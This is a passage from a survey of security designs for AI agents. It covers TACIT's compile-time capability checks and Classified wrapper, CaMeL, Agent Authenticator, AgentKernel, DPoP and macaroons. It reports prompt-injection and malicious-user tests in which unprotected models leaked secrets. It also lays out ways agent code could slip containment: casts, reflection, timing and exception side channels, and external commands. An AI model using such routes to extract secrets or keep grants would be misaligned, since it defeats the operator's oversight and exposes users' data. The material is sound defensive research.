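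This protects nothing if the agent has another way to act. lampepfl's *TACIT* documentation therefore recommends switching off the agent's built-in tools for running commands, handling files and fetching web pages. An agent that kept them could read a secret file without going through the compiler.

### What a capture set records

A type usually describes the shape of a value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Capture checking, an experimental extension to Scala 3, adds a capture set to the type, which lists the capabilities the value can reach. In an example from Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, a logger that writes messages to a file named `out` has the type `Logger^{out}`, meaning a `Logger` that can reach `out`.

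Functions have capture sets too. A function that takes some text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. `String` is the input, `Unit` means that the function returns nothing useful, and `{f}` shows that it can access the file. If the set is empty, the type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> Unit`, and the function is pure. It holds no capabilities, so it can't write to a file, send a web request or print anything.

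The compiler infers most capture sets. Each set lists every capability a value might use, even if the value never uses it, so the compiler sometimes rejects harmless code. The compiler accepts a pure function wherever the program allows a function with capabilities, but not the reverse.

Older object-capability languages such as E enforce their rules while the program runs. They prevent a program from forging a reference, but the program can't check which references a function from an unknown source holds. KeyKOS's factory solved a similar problem for whole programs by inspecting their keys before they started. Capture checking does this for each function, with fairly little overhead. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that it took less than 15% of the compile time for Scala's standard library.

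### A file grant that ends with its block

TACIT's library gives out access to files through a function named `requestFileSystem`. The caller names a directory and supplies a block of code. The function creates a grant for that directory, runs the block with it, and then withdraws it. Odersky and colleagues show how an agent might try to keep the grant:

```scala
val bad = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
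  () => fs.access("secret.txt").read()
```

Inside the block, the grant is named `fs`. The second line builds a function that would read the file only when called, and the block returns that function. If this worked, `bad` would still contain the grant after the block ended.

The compiler rejects the code by comparing two types:

1. The new function uses `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`.
2. The declaration of `requestFileSystem` says that its result has some type `T`, which has to make sense outside the block.
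3. Outside the block there is no `fs`, so `T` cannot mention it.
4. The function's type does mention it, so the function cannot be the result.

Putting the grant in a list or an outside variable fails for the same reason. File handles also carry the grant in their types. In one experiment, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from a block, probably just to use them later, and the compiler rejected the code.

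So when a block ends, no code outside it holds the grant. Redell's forwarder has a similar effect, but Alice has to remember to switch it off. The block doesn't require that step, though it suits only access that should end when a piece of code finishes.

TACIT's library checks each file path when the program runs, and raises an error if the path leads outside the chosen directory. The compiler does not do this check because a program may build a path as it runs. The agent's own code chooses the directory, and the published declaration of `requestFileSystem` does not require anyone's approval. To keep an agent inside one project, an operator has to build that limit into the library or run TACIT under an account that can access only that project.

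### Why safe mode forbids casts and reflection

All of this fails if the agent can get round the type checker, which ordinary Scala allows. For example, a type cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. If the agent casts a function that writes to a file from `String ->{f} Unit` to `String -> Unit`, the function still writes to the file, but its type no longer mentions `f`, so the compiler would accept it where a pure function is required.

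Reflection would let an agent forge a grant. It allows a running program to look up classes and methods by name, which the compiler cannot check in advance. For example, code needs an `IOCapability` object to print or to call `requestFileSystem`. The library makes its constructor private, so agent code cannot ordinarily create one. But Scala usually runs on Java's platform, where reflection can call private constructors.

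TACIT therefore restricts the agent to a subset of Scala called *Safe Mode*, which forbids unchecked casts, reflection and the annotations that switch off checks. Safe Mode also limits the libraries the code may use. Without this limit, the agent could ignore `requestFileSystem` and open files with Java's standard functions, which rely on ambient authority.

Programmers can mark a library as safe after reviewing it. One example is a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message before sending it. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* points out that the agent cannot use this marking in its own code, since it could then approve any code it wrote.

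Safe mode does allow exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because too many ordinary operations can cause one. But an exception can reveal information. For example, an agent could write a function that divides by zero only if a password begins with "a", then watch for the error. TACIT catches exceptions at runtime and turns them into ordinary values, which it can hide like any other secret.

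Safe mode is new and may still have gaps. Scala introduced it as an experimental feature in version 3.8.3, and the notes for a test release of 3.8.4 list several fixes, including one that blocks a kind of mutable storage from Scala's internal libraries that safe mode had let through. TACIT did not use the compiler's safe mode at first. According to lampepfl, it searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns, and the developers planned to switch to the official version. This search is weaker than safe mode because it catches only the dangerous names that someone has thought to list. Anyone who adds a database function to TACIT's library, for example, is supposed to add patterns that stop agents from using Java's database library directly.

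The theory has stronger support. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) proves type safety for an extended form of capture checking in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. The proof covers a mathematical model of the programming language, not the compiler's code. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode has yet to be proved to provide the promised protection.

### The Classified wrapper

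An agent often has to work with information that its model should not receive. For instance, a user might want a summary of confidential contracts when the agent's model runs on another company's servers. In TACIT, the operator lists the directories that hold confidential files. Code that reads one of these files gets the text inside an object called `Classified`, and the library gives the agent no function for taking the text out.

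The agent can still process the text by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method. TACIT applies the function to the hidden text and puts the result in a new wrapper. The declaration of `map` has a plain arrow, so `map` accepts only pure functions. For example, the compiler allows a function that removes spaces from the ends of a document, because it is pure.

In one test, an agent read a GitHub key and passed `map` a function that would print it. Printing requires an `IOCapability`, so the function's capture set was not empty and the compiler rejected the code. Another agent tried to write classified text to a file from inside `map` and failed for the same reason. That file was in the secrets directory too, so the agent may have been doing legitimate work. The library provides `writeClassified` for such writes.

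An agent can also try to print the wrapper. TACIT sends printed output to both the agent and the user's terminal. Both get the same output for ordinary values, but when the agent prints a wrapper, it gets only the string `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real content. If the user asks how long a summary is, the agent can compute the length with `map` and print it. The user sees the number, and the agent gets the redacted string again.

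Summarising a contract takes a language model, but the agent's own model cannot do it. TACIT therefore offers a function called `chat`, which sends wrapped text to a second model that the operator trusts, ideally one running on the user's own machine. The answer is also wrapped. If the contract contains a hidden instruction, the second model can at worst write a bad summary, because it has no tools.

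The compiler treats `chat` as harmless because its type lists no capabilities. But `chat` sends text to whatever server the operator has configured, and lampepfl says TACIT works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface. If an operator entered the address of an untrusted cloud service, the code would still compile, and the service would receive every classified document the agent summarised.

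The wrapper is also less useful for API keys than for documents. An agent has to send a key to a service to log in, but web requests need a network capability, so the agent cannot make them inside `map`. The published library's web request functions accept only ordinary text. A developer who wanted an agent to use a classified key would have to add what amounts to a small broker, a trusted function that takes the wrapped key and sends it to one particular service.

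### Keeping in the grant and keeping in the data

The block prevents the agent from keeping its access to a directory, but the text of a file can still leave the block because it is a string with an empty capture set. The wrapper can also leave the block and remain in the session for days, because it gives no access to the directory, but its content stays hidden.

| What the agent's code does | Does it compile? | What the agent receives |
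|---|---|---|
| Reads an ordinary file in the block and returns the text | Yes | The text |
| Returns the file's handle from the block | No | An error message |
| Reads a classified file and prints the wrapper | Yes | `Classified(****)` |
| Prints the classified text from inside `map` | No | An error message |

A file descriptor and Endo's directory mount give only the protection in the first two rows. If a project's configuration file contains an API key and the operator has not listed it as classified, TACIT will pass the agent the key as ordinary text. Marking everything as classified would prevent this but make the agent much less capable. VirtusLab notes that agents are useful largely because they can read and understand files, emails and web pages.

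### Testing whether secrets leak

Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents, and asked agents to work on it. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were simple notes to developers. Others imitated system messages, claimed that the secrets were fake test data or supplied Scala code for reading them. In another 11 trials the user was the attacker, and either asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency.

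Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once with the secrets as plain text. These are the shares of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Trials | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious users | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
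| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious users | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

The totals make the unprotected agents look safer than they were, because most trials were injections, which rarely worked. MiniMax gave secrets to 8 of the 11 malicious users, and Claude gave them to 2. The wrapper made this difference irrelevant, which is its main attraction for anyone who has to use a cheaper or less carefully trained model.

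These results are better evidence than CapSeal's, because some of the attacks succeeded without the protection. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so the results show that TACIT blocks the ordinary route to a secret but provide little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who studied the compiler for mistakes.

Both agents completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper than without it. Claude completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Claude's lower score without the wrapper comes partly from their set-up. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

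### What writing Scala costs the agent

Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, using three models and averaging ten runs of each task. TACIT scored higher in every comparison, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, even though models have seen little code that uses capture checking. The researchers attribute the higher scores to clearer data types and the compiler's error messages.

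On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real software bugs for agents to fix, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. That is a difference of five bugs, which could easily be chance. Odersky and colleagues think programming tasks may rely more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

The agents seldom had to rewrite their code on τ²-bench. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the pieces of code needed a retry, and those needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many of the errors were unrelated to security, such as failing to escape a dollar sign in a Scala string. Each compilation took less than a second, so most of a retry's time was spent waiting for the model to write new code.

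Models have had more trouble with more ambitious uses of the compiler. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, lets the agent's code call the model again from within the program, and the compiler checks each new piece of code in place. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of τ²-bench tasks. Zhao and colleagues call this on par with ordinary tool calls, but tool calls solved 90.0% in their own results. With a weaker Gemini model, the compiler rejected 89% of the code written for one set of tasks, which kept that code from doing harm but also from helping the customer.

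### How TACIT differs from CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known alternative. It also has a model write code, but it tracks data while the code runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with checks made in advance, describes the original method:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
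3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, such as an email address, a second model with no tools extracts it. The planning model never reads the document.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

For example, a policy could stop the agent from emailing a contract to an address not on the contract's list of readers. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they are descriptions attached to data, and holding one gives no access to anything.

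Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems as opposites because CaMeL tracks data at runtime and TACIT tracks code before it runs. They claim several advantages for TACIT. CaMeL cannot require a function to be pure, and its plans cannot define their own functions, whereas TACIT's agents can use nearly all of Scala. Without capture sets, checking such programs in advance would require an analysis whose running time can grow exponentially with program length. With capture sets, each function's type lists what the function holds, so the compiler can check the pieces separately.

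They also object that CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters a model's context as ordinary text. TACIT avoids this because its agent never receives the text of a classified value. The objection matters mostly in long conversations, where the planning model can read an earlier answer. Within a single request, CaMeL keeps untrusted values away from that model.

CaMeL has some advantages over TACIT. Its plan is complete before any untrusted text arrives, so an injection cannot add a step. TACIT's agent reads ordinary web pages and files as it goes, and an injection can redirect it to anything its grants allow. CaMeL's labels are also more detailed. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) say in *Language-Based Agent Control* that TACIT enforces only a "limited form" of control over information. TACIT's wrapper records that a text is secret, but not from whom. If a company kept two customers'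 files in classified directories, an agent with access to both could copy one customer's data into the other's file.

AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, allows a rough comparison between TACIT and CaMeL. It covers banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT with the two models for which CaMeL results had been published. One of 1,926 injections succeeded. In that trial, an attacker had planted praise for a different hotel in the reviews of the one the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. No secret or grant leaked. CaMeL's results for the same models also include one successful injection.

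TACIT and CaMeL differ more in how many tasks they complete. With o4-mini, CaMeL did better in all four areas, and in office work it completed 81.4% of tasks against TACIT's 52.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were mixed except in travel, where TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%. Odersky and colleagues call the scores comparable, which is a fair description only if one averages over large differences.

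Blocking AgentDojo's attacks is also less impressive now. Zhou and colleagues found that four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 of its Slack attacks with no policy in force. They therefore used a harder test for their own system, ELBA, which checks agents' code with Haskell's types. Whenever a model received an injection, they removed its real task and left only the attacker's text. Without a policy, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With a policy, all 735 attacks on each model failed, but Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 351 tasks, down from 523. This supports the general idea of using types to contain a fully hijacked agent, but Odersky and colleagues report no equivalent test of TACIT.

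### What the compiler cannot check

TACIT's guarantee does not cover timing. An agent could pass `map` a pure function that runs for ten seconds if the first character of a password is "a" and finishes at once otherwise. The function sends nothing, but the agent can measure how long the call took. Odersky and colleagues mention this as a way to leak a single bit. An agent that repeated it with different tests could presumably recover a whole password. KeyKOS's factory had the same weakness.

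External commands are a larger practical problem, because Scala's rules don't apply to the programs they start. The library lets code run programs from a list of permitted names, and its documentation gives `pip` and `python` as examples. A Python program can open any file that the user can, including a classified one, and print it as ordinary text. Odersky and colleagues advise permitting only narrow commands, such as `git diff`, and running TACIT inside an operating-system sandbox when security is critical.

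The operator also has to trust the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, the second model and TACIT's library. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines, which one person could review. Each new service also needs its own functions, which took a few hundred lines for τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. A mistake in these functions could give the agent more access than intended.

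The compiler does not check whether an agent uses its access sensibly. An agent with a grant for a project directory can delete everything in it with code that compiles. LACUNA's results on AgentDojo may reflect this. Eight of the 1,898 injections succeeded, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the compiler cannot block an attacker who misuses access that the task needs.

TACIT's design also covers delegation between agents. One agent could give another some of its own grants, and the compiler would reject any code from the second agent that used grants beyond those. Channels between agents could be capabilities too, so an agent could contact only the agents it had a reference to. Odersky and colleagues have not yet evaluated this with several agents working together.

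## Identity keys the agent cannot read: Agent Authenticator and AgentKernel

TACIT and CapSeal restrict what an agent does on the user's side, but the remote service usually still accepts an ordinary API key. Vaults and proxies keep that key away from the model, as Ganesan points out, but it remains a bearer token that anyone who breaks into the broker can copy.

A service can instead give access to whoever can sign with a particular private key. The key stays in a chip or a protected process, and the agent can only ask for signatures. If each agent has its own key, the signatures also show which agent is calling.

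### How a non-exportable key works

Many computers and phones have secure hardware for keys, such as the TPM chip in most Windows PCs and the Secure Enclave in Apple devices. A program can have the hardware create a key pair and return the public key. It can later use the hardware to sign data with the private key, but it cannot read that key.

The service stores only the public key, so a thief who copies its database cannot log in as the agent. Lemmer Webber's key pairs for saved references have the same advantage.

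Malware on the agent's machine may still be able to request signatures, but only until the owner removes it or switches the machine off.

### What a DPoP proof leaves out

Most services expect an access token, so designers need a way to tie the token to a private key. DPoP does this by having the client sign a proof with that key for each request. The issuer typically puts a hash of the client's public key in the token, and the service checks that the hash matches the key in the proof.

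However, the proof covers only the request's HTTP method, such as `GET` or `POST`, and its address up to the question mark. It leaves out the body and any query parameters, so a proof made for `GET /files?id=12` is also valid for `GET /files?id=13`.

This gap is wider for agents than for most web applications because an MCP client normally sends every tool call to a remote server as a `POST` request to the same address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. If an agent asks its code host to read an issue, the proof attached to that request would also match a request to delete a repository.

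Software that handles the request unencrypted, such as a company's gateway or a malicious package inside the harness, could exploit this by keeping the token and the proof but replacing the body. An eavesdropper on the network can't do this, because encryption protects the whole request. A service that remembers each proof's identifier will refuse to accept it twice, but that doesn't stop this attack, because the altered request would arrive first.

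The gap also makes DPoP weak evidence after an incident. A stored proof shows that someone used the agent's key at a certain address and time, but not what they asked for.

### A passkey for agents

Many people log in to websites with a non-exportable key called a passkey. A phone or computer creates a key pair for each website, usually in secure hardware. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the website's address. The browser supplies the address, so a fake banking page cannot obtain a signature that the real bank would accept. Agents cannot use passkeys by themselves, because every login requires a gesture from a person, such as touching a fingerprint sensor.

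Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, aims to give agents the same protection without requiring a gesture each time. A background program, the authenticator, holds the keys in secure hardware. It runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox and creates a separate key for each agent at each service. A key for a code host is therefore useless at a package registry, and a service can revoke one agent's key without affecting the user's other agents.

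The harness takes over the browser's job of passing the service's address to the authenticator. It owns the agent's network connections, so it can read the address from the live encrypted connection. The model can request an action but cannot choose the address that the signature covers. On a phishing page like those in CredLeakBench, the model would have no password to submit, and the authenticator would have no key for the fake address.

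A person sets the limits on each key by signing a mandate. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval each time, and an expiry date. It also states whether the agent may delegate and how well the hardware must protect the key. The person signs it with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge, so existing phones and computers need no modification.

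Services need some way to judge a key's protection without understanding every manufacturer's hardware. The hardware can sign a statement about how it stores the key, and the authenticator converts that evidence into one of four assurance levels, which a separate verifier checks:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| AL0 | The key is in ordinary software. |
| AL1 | The key is in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only an identity from its cloud platform. |
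| AL2 | The key is in dedicated secure hardware, but the machine's other software is not isolated. |
| AL3 | The key is in a protected area of the processor that also isolates the agent's code, and the hardware has measured which harness is running. |

A package registry could then require AL2 and a person's approval to publish a package. A laptop would typically reach AL2, while AL3 requires special cloud hardware.

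### One login, from challenge to token

Suppose an agent needs to merge a change at `code.example`, and its mandate allows merging only with approval. The service already has the agent's public key and signed mandate from an earlier registration.

1. The harness connects to `code.example`, which sends a challenge that it will accept only once.
2. The harness gives the authenticator the challenge, the requested action and the address from the connection.
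3. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers this service and action and has not expired, and that the key still meets the required assurance level.
4. The authenticator assembles a record called AgentData. It contains the address, the challenge, the action, the mandate's hash, the assurance level and a counter.
5. The authenticator sends a summary of the merge to the person's phone. The person approves it with a passkey, whose signature covers the hash of this AgentData and so cannot approve anything else.
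6. The authenticator signs the AgentData with the agent's key and attaches the approval.
7. The service checks the signatures and every value in the record, and confirms that nobody has revoked the key.
8. The service issues a short-lived access token and uses DPoP to bind it to the agent's key.

A routine action, such as reading an issue, skips step 5.

This only partly closes the gap in DPoP. AgentData names the action, but the request that performs the merge carries an access token and a DPoP proof. If the token allowed merging in general, software that could alter the request might merge a different change than the person approved. The service can prevent this by limiting the token to the approved action. Ganesan's design supports such limits through Rich Authorization Requests, a standard for describing permissions in detail.

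The service uses the counter to detect cloned keys. The counter must rise with every login, or the service revokes the key. Suppose a thief copies a key when its counter is at 40, then logs in with 41. The service accepts the login. When the real agent next logs in, it also presents 41, and the service revokes the key. The thief has access until then, and the revocation locks out both of them. An honest agent could also have its key revoked if it started two logins at once and the second arrived first, so an agent working on several tasks in parallel would need to log in for them one at a time.

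The authenticator also logs every action it signs or refuses, in a cryptographic chain like CapSeal's. Unlike in CapSeal's prototype, each login includes the latest link, so the services hold copies that would contradict a rewritten log. An administrator could still stop the authenticator, but this would leave a detectable gap.

### Handing a task to a second agent

Suppose the agent at `code.example` runs on a developer's laptop and needs a second agent, in the cloud, to sort bug reports. The first agent's key cannot leave the laptop, so the second agent gets its own:

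1. The first agent's mandate must allow delegation. Otherwise the process stops here.
2. The cloud machine's hardware signs a measurement of the software it is running. If this matches the expected value, the second agent gets a new key that lasts for one task.
3. The second agent receives a child mandate. If the first mandate covers editing issues and opening pull requests until Friday, the child mandate might cover only editing issues until this evening.
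4. The child mandate is valid only if its services and actions are a subset of the first mandate's. It cannot expire later or accept a lower assurance level.
5. The second agent logs in with its own key, so the service can log its actions separately from the first agent's.

The same rule applies if the second agent delegates to a third, so access can only narrow along the chain.

Ganesan defines a mandate as a statement that a person signs, but does not specify who signs a child mandate. If a person has to sign each one, an agent that starts fifty helpers would send its user fifty requests. If the first agent's authenticator can sign instead, delegation is quick, but the user may not know that the helpers exist. In E, the first agent would only need to send a helper a reference in a message.

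### What the design would stop, and what it would not

Ganesan expects the design to block three of the five incidents in the paper: Comment and Control, Nx and Shai-Hulud. It would contain the other two, the GitHub MCP leak and the flaws in coding agents' own safeguards. Ganesan based these judgements on reading about the incidents, and some look generous. The Nx malware would still have taken any of the developers' own keys left on disk. A mandate limited to one public repository would have stopped the GitHub leak, but a user who works on many repositories might well list them all in the mandate.

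Nobody has built a full Agent Authenticator. Ganesan reports no measurements and describes the security analysis as informal. The planned next steps are working versions for Linux, macOS and one type of protected cloud hardware, and a formal model that a protocol verifier can check.

The laptop version is probably the weakest part. Secure hardware prevents the key from being copied, but on most desktop systems it cannot identify the program requesting a signature. The authenticator therefore checks whether the request comes from a process it launched or one of that process's descendants. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check. A malicious package might not need to defeat it, because if the agent installs the package, the install script is a descendant of the agent and would seem to pass. The mandate would then be the only limit on what the script could do.

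The hardware's signed statements also create a privacy risk, because services that compare them could recognise the same machine in different places. Sending only the assurance level reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Another obstacle is that services have to accept the new logins. For those that don't, the authenticator can act through a broker that holds an ordinary token. The token stays hidden from the model, but it is still a bearer token, and the authenticator records these actions at AL1 or lower.

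### AgentKernel and its identity card

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the identity key one part of a larger system that also filters what an agent reads, tracks where its memories came from and limits what its tools can do. A trusted program called the Agent Kernel, separate from the operating system's kernel, creates the agent's key pair and keeps the private half. The agent's code gets an opaque signing handle. It can use the handle to request a signature, much as a program uses a file descriptor to request a read, but not to obtain the key.

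Agent Authenticator gives an agent a different key for each service, whereas AgentKernel gives it one key and an identity card that describes it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on how agents from different organisations can trust one another, defines the card as:

card = Sign<sub>registry</sub>(identifier ‖ public key ‖ *S*<sub>max</sub>)

The symbol ‖ joins the parts into one message, and *S*<sub>max</sub> is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever have. A central registry signs the card, much as a certificate authority signs a website's certificate. The card ties the agent to four things:

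| What the card binds | Evidence | The registry's part |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer's signing key | Verifies that the developer has enrolled |
| Code | A hash of the agent's code or container image | Checks the hash when it issues the card |
| Operator | A person's login through an account such as Google or GitHub | Ties the login to the card |
| Deployment | The customer, environment and region | Records them when it issues the card |

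An API key provides none of this information. A bank dealing with a supplier's purchasing agent could check who wrote the agent and which company runs it. But the registry checks the code when it issues the card, so the card alone does not show that the same code is running a week later. A prompt injection does not change the code, so a hijacked agent would still present a valid card. Agent Authenticator's AL3 at least measures the harness before releasing a key, though it would not detect an injection either.

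*S*<sub>max</sub> is only an upper limit. The agent's actual permissions are those that the developer, the operator and the current context all allow:

*S*<sub>eff</sub> = *S*<sub>dev</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ops</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ctx</sub>

If the developer permits reading files, browsing and email, the operator permits reading files and browsing, and the context permits only reading files, the agent can only read files. If an operator permits everything by mistake, the developer's limit still applies. To start a second agent, the first requests a child card from the Agent Kernel. The child card's permissions must fit within the parent card's, and it expires no later than the parent card. Revoking the parent card also revokes every card below it.

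How well the key is protected depends on the deployment. Zou and colleagues describe three tiers: a file that only its owner's account can read, the operating system's keychain, and a protected area of the processor. They write that the key never leaves its trust boundary in any tier. But in the first tier, any program running under the owner's account can copy the file, and the Nx malware collected this kind of file. Their claim therefore holds for that tier only if the Agent Kernel runs under its own account.

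The Agent Kernel's location raises a similar doubt, because Zou and colleagues allow it to be a library embedded in the agent's application. Unless the library only forwards requests to a separate process, a compromised agent could tamper with it. They criticise Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for the same weakness, since its policy engine shares a process with the agent.

The paper lists many limitations. The guarantees fail if an agent keeps any credentials or file access outside the Agent Kernel, and whoever installs the kernel must prevent this. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge a card for any agent. Some of the trusted parts are language models, which attackers might fool. Part of the enforcement also relies on a Linux feature with limited support on macOS and Windows.

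AgentKernel is so far only a design. Zou and colleagues report no measurements of its speed or security, and they have not checked their security arguments by computer. They give it full marks throughout a comparison with six existing systems, but these are their own ratings of a design against software that people can already run. *InterSAGE* likewise leaves its proofs and benchmarks to later papers.

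### Should access depend on who is asking?

Both designs assume that a service should know which agent is calling. Advocates of object capabilities reject the caller's identity as a basis for granting access. In KeyKOS and E, security comes from controlling which objects receive references, and an object does not check who sent a message.

The confused deputy is their best argument. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, GitHub's server could have verified beyond doubt that the caller was the user's own agent, and it would still have handed over the private repositories. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes a similar point about the identity systems now being built for agents on the web, which can identify who is making a request but not whether the service should grant it.

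Delegation is another reason. If access depends on identity, someone has to register every helper before it can do anything, and people in a hurry will share a credential instead. Refusing unregistered helpers does not keep them out, because a registered agent can act as their proxy.

Defenders of agent identity reply that someone has to answer for what an agent does. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that shared credentials leave no reliable way to hold anyone accountable. The problem is most serious for financial transactions and health records, where a party must not be able to deny an action later.

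A service can attribute actions to an agent, however, without using identity to decide access. Cloudflare's chat-room stub puts the agent's name on every message, although the supervisor does not check who is calling. Inside one company, it is enough to give each agent its own reference and log its use. Between companies, this is weaker evidence, because a log is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. If a supplier's agent orders a thousand laptops and the supplier denies it, the seller's log proves little, but a signature from the agent's key is evidence that a third party can check. This seems to be the strongest case for identity keys, and services that use them can still use capabilities to decide what the agent may do.

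Even a signature identifies only the key. If a hidden instruction caused the order, the record would show the supplier's agent acting within its mandate and would not mention the attacker.

### NIST's recommendations

NIST's cybersecurity centre began a project on agent identity with a concept paper in February 2026. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public how organisations might identify agents, including whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware. The August post draws on the replies. It argues that most of the problems are decades old and that existing standards can already solve many of them. Its main recommendations are these:

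- Give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it, and don't let it borrow a person's login.
- Replace static API keys with short-lived tokens that work only for one service and a narrow set of actions, and use DPoP to limit theft.
- Run local agents in a sandbox or a hardened harness instead of giving them the user's own account.
- Don't rely too heavily on asking people for approval.

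NIST is less confident about consumers. A shop does not control its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password. Standards for tying an agent's credentials to its user are at an early stage, and NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

A reader's comment on the post describes a problem that none of this solves. After an agent gets permission, it may switch tools, delegate or take another route to its goal. It may then no longer be doing what its user authorised, even if every identity is known and every permission is valid.

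In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series.

The August post's warning about approvals applies to Agent Authenticator, which relies on them for its riskiest actions. Attackers already break into accounts by sending login prompts until the owner taps "allow", and NIST expects agents that ask for approval too often to train their users into the same habit. Ganesan's design requires approval only for the actions listed in the mandate and shows people exactly what they are signing, but nobody has yet tested whether they read it.

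## Signed tokens that can be copied and passed on

Anyone can copy the mandate that a person signs for Agent Authenticator, but nobody can alter it without invalidating the signature. Several other designs write the agent's access itself as a signed string that lists what its holder may do. The holder can save, email or leak the string.

### How a macaroon works

A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add restrictions. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the design in *Macaroons* (2014) as a replacement for the simple cookies and tokens that cloud services pass around. The design relies on HMAC, a function that produces a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

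The service that issues a macaroon chooses a secret key *k* and a public identifier, and computes the first signature. Each added restriction then replaces the signature with a new one, using the old signature as the key:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*<sub>new</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>old</sub>, restriction)

In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a storage service keeps data in numbered chunks. The first signature, abbreviated, is `90..fc`, and a token with that signature gives access to every chunk. Its holder can narrow it in two steps:

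1. The holder computes HMAC(`90..fc`, "chunk ∈ {100..500}") and gets `f5..30`. The new token contains the identifier, the restriction and `f5..30`, but not `90..fc`.
2. Whoever has that token computes HMAC(`f5..30`, "operation == read") and gets `0a..9f`. The resulting token contains both restrictions and only the last signature.

Neither step requires contacting the service. When a request arrives, the service starts from *k*, repeats the calculation over the identifier and the restrictions, and compares the result with the token's signature. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

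Suppose an agent has the final token and wants to write to a chunk. If it deletes "operation == read", it needs the signature `f5..30`, which its token does not contain and it cannot compute from `0a..9f`. Changing the range would require `90..fc`. The agent can add a restriction that allows chunks 1 to 1,000, but the earlier restriction to chunks 100 to 500 still applies.

But whoever narrowed the token may still have the wider version, so a harness that narrows a macaroon for its agent has to keep the original out of the model context.

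A restriction can also require proof from another service. A macaroon might work only if a login service confirms that the user is Bob. The login service issues a second macaroon as proof, perhaps valid for a few minutes, and the holder presents both. The storage service needs no relationship with the login service and never receives Bob's name. A company could require a new fraud check for each of an agent's payments this way, and could cut the agent off by refusing the next check.

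The main drawback is that checking a macaroon requires the secret key, so in practice only the service that issued it can check it. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant without this limit, but admit that macaroons' only real advantage over older signed certificates is that they are faster and easier to adopt.

### Where capability researchers place these tokens

In March 2026, in *Comparing capability systems*, Alan Karp asked specialists to help sort capability systems into types. Karp listed three: object references, as in Endo; opaque tokens, which are random strings; and certificates, including macaroons. The holder of an opaque token has to ask the issuer to exchange it for one with narrower permissions, but a certificate holder can narrow the permissions alone, even offline.

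Mark Miller, who wrote *Robust Composition*, distinguished live protocols such as E's from offline certificates, and called macaroons "at least adjacent" to the certificates. In a live protocol, two machines share a secret key for the session. The receiver knows that a message came from the other machine, but cannot prove this to anyone else because it could have written the message itself. A public-key signature lets the receiver prove it to others. But macaroons are like live protocols in this respect, because a service that can check a macaroon could also have made it.

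Karp was preparing advice for a committee of the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group that develops identity standards. The committee wants agents in different organisations to be able to delegate access to one another, so it had ruled out systems that work only within one machine. Karp expected the committee to choose zcaps, a certificate format.

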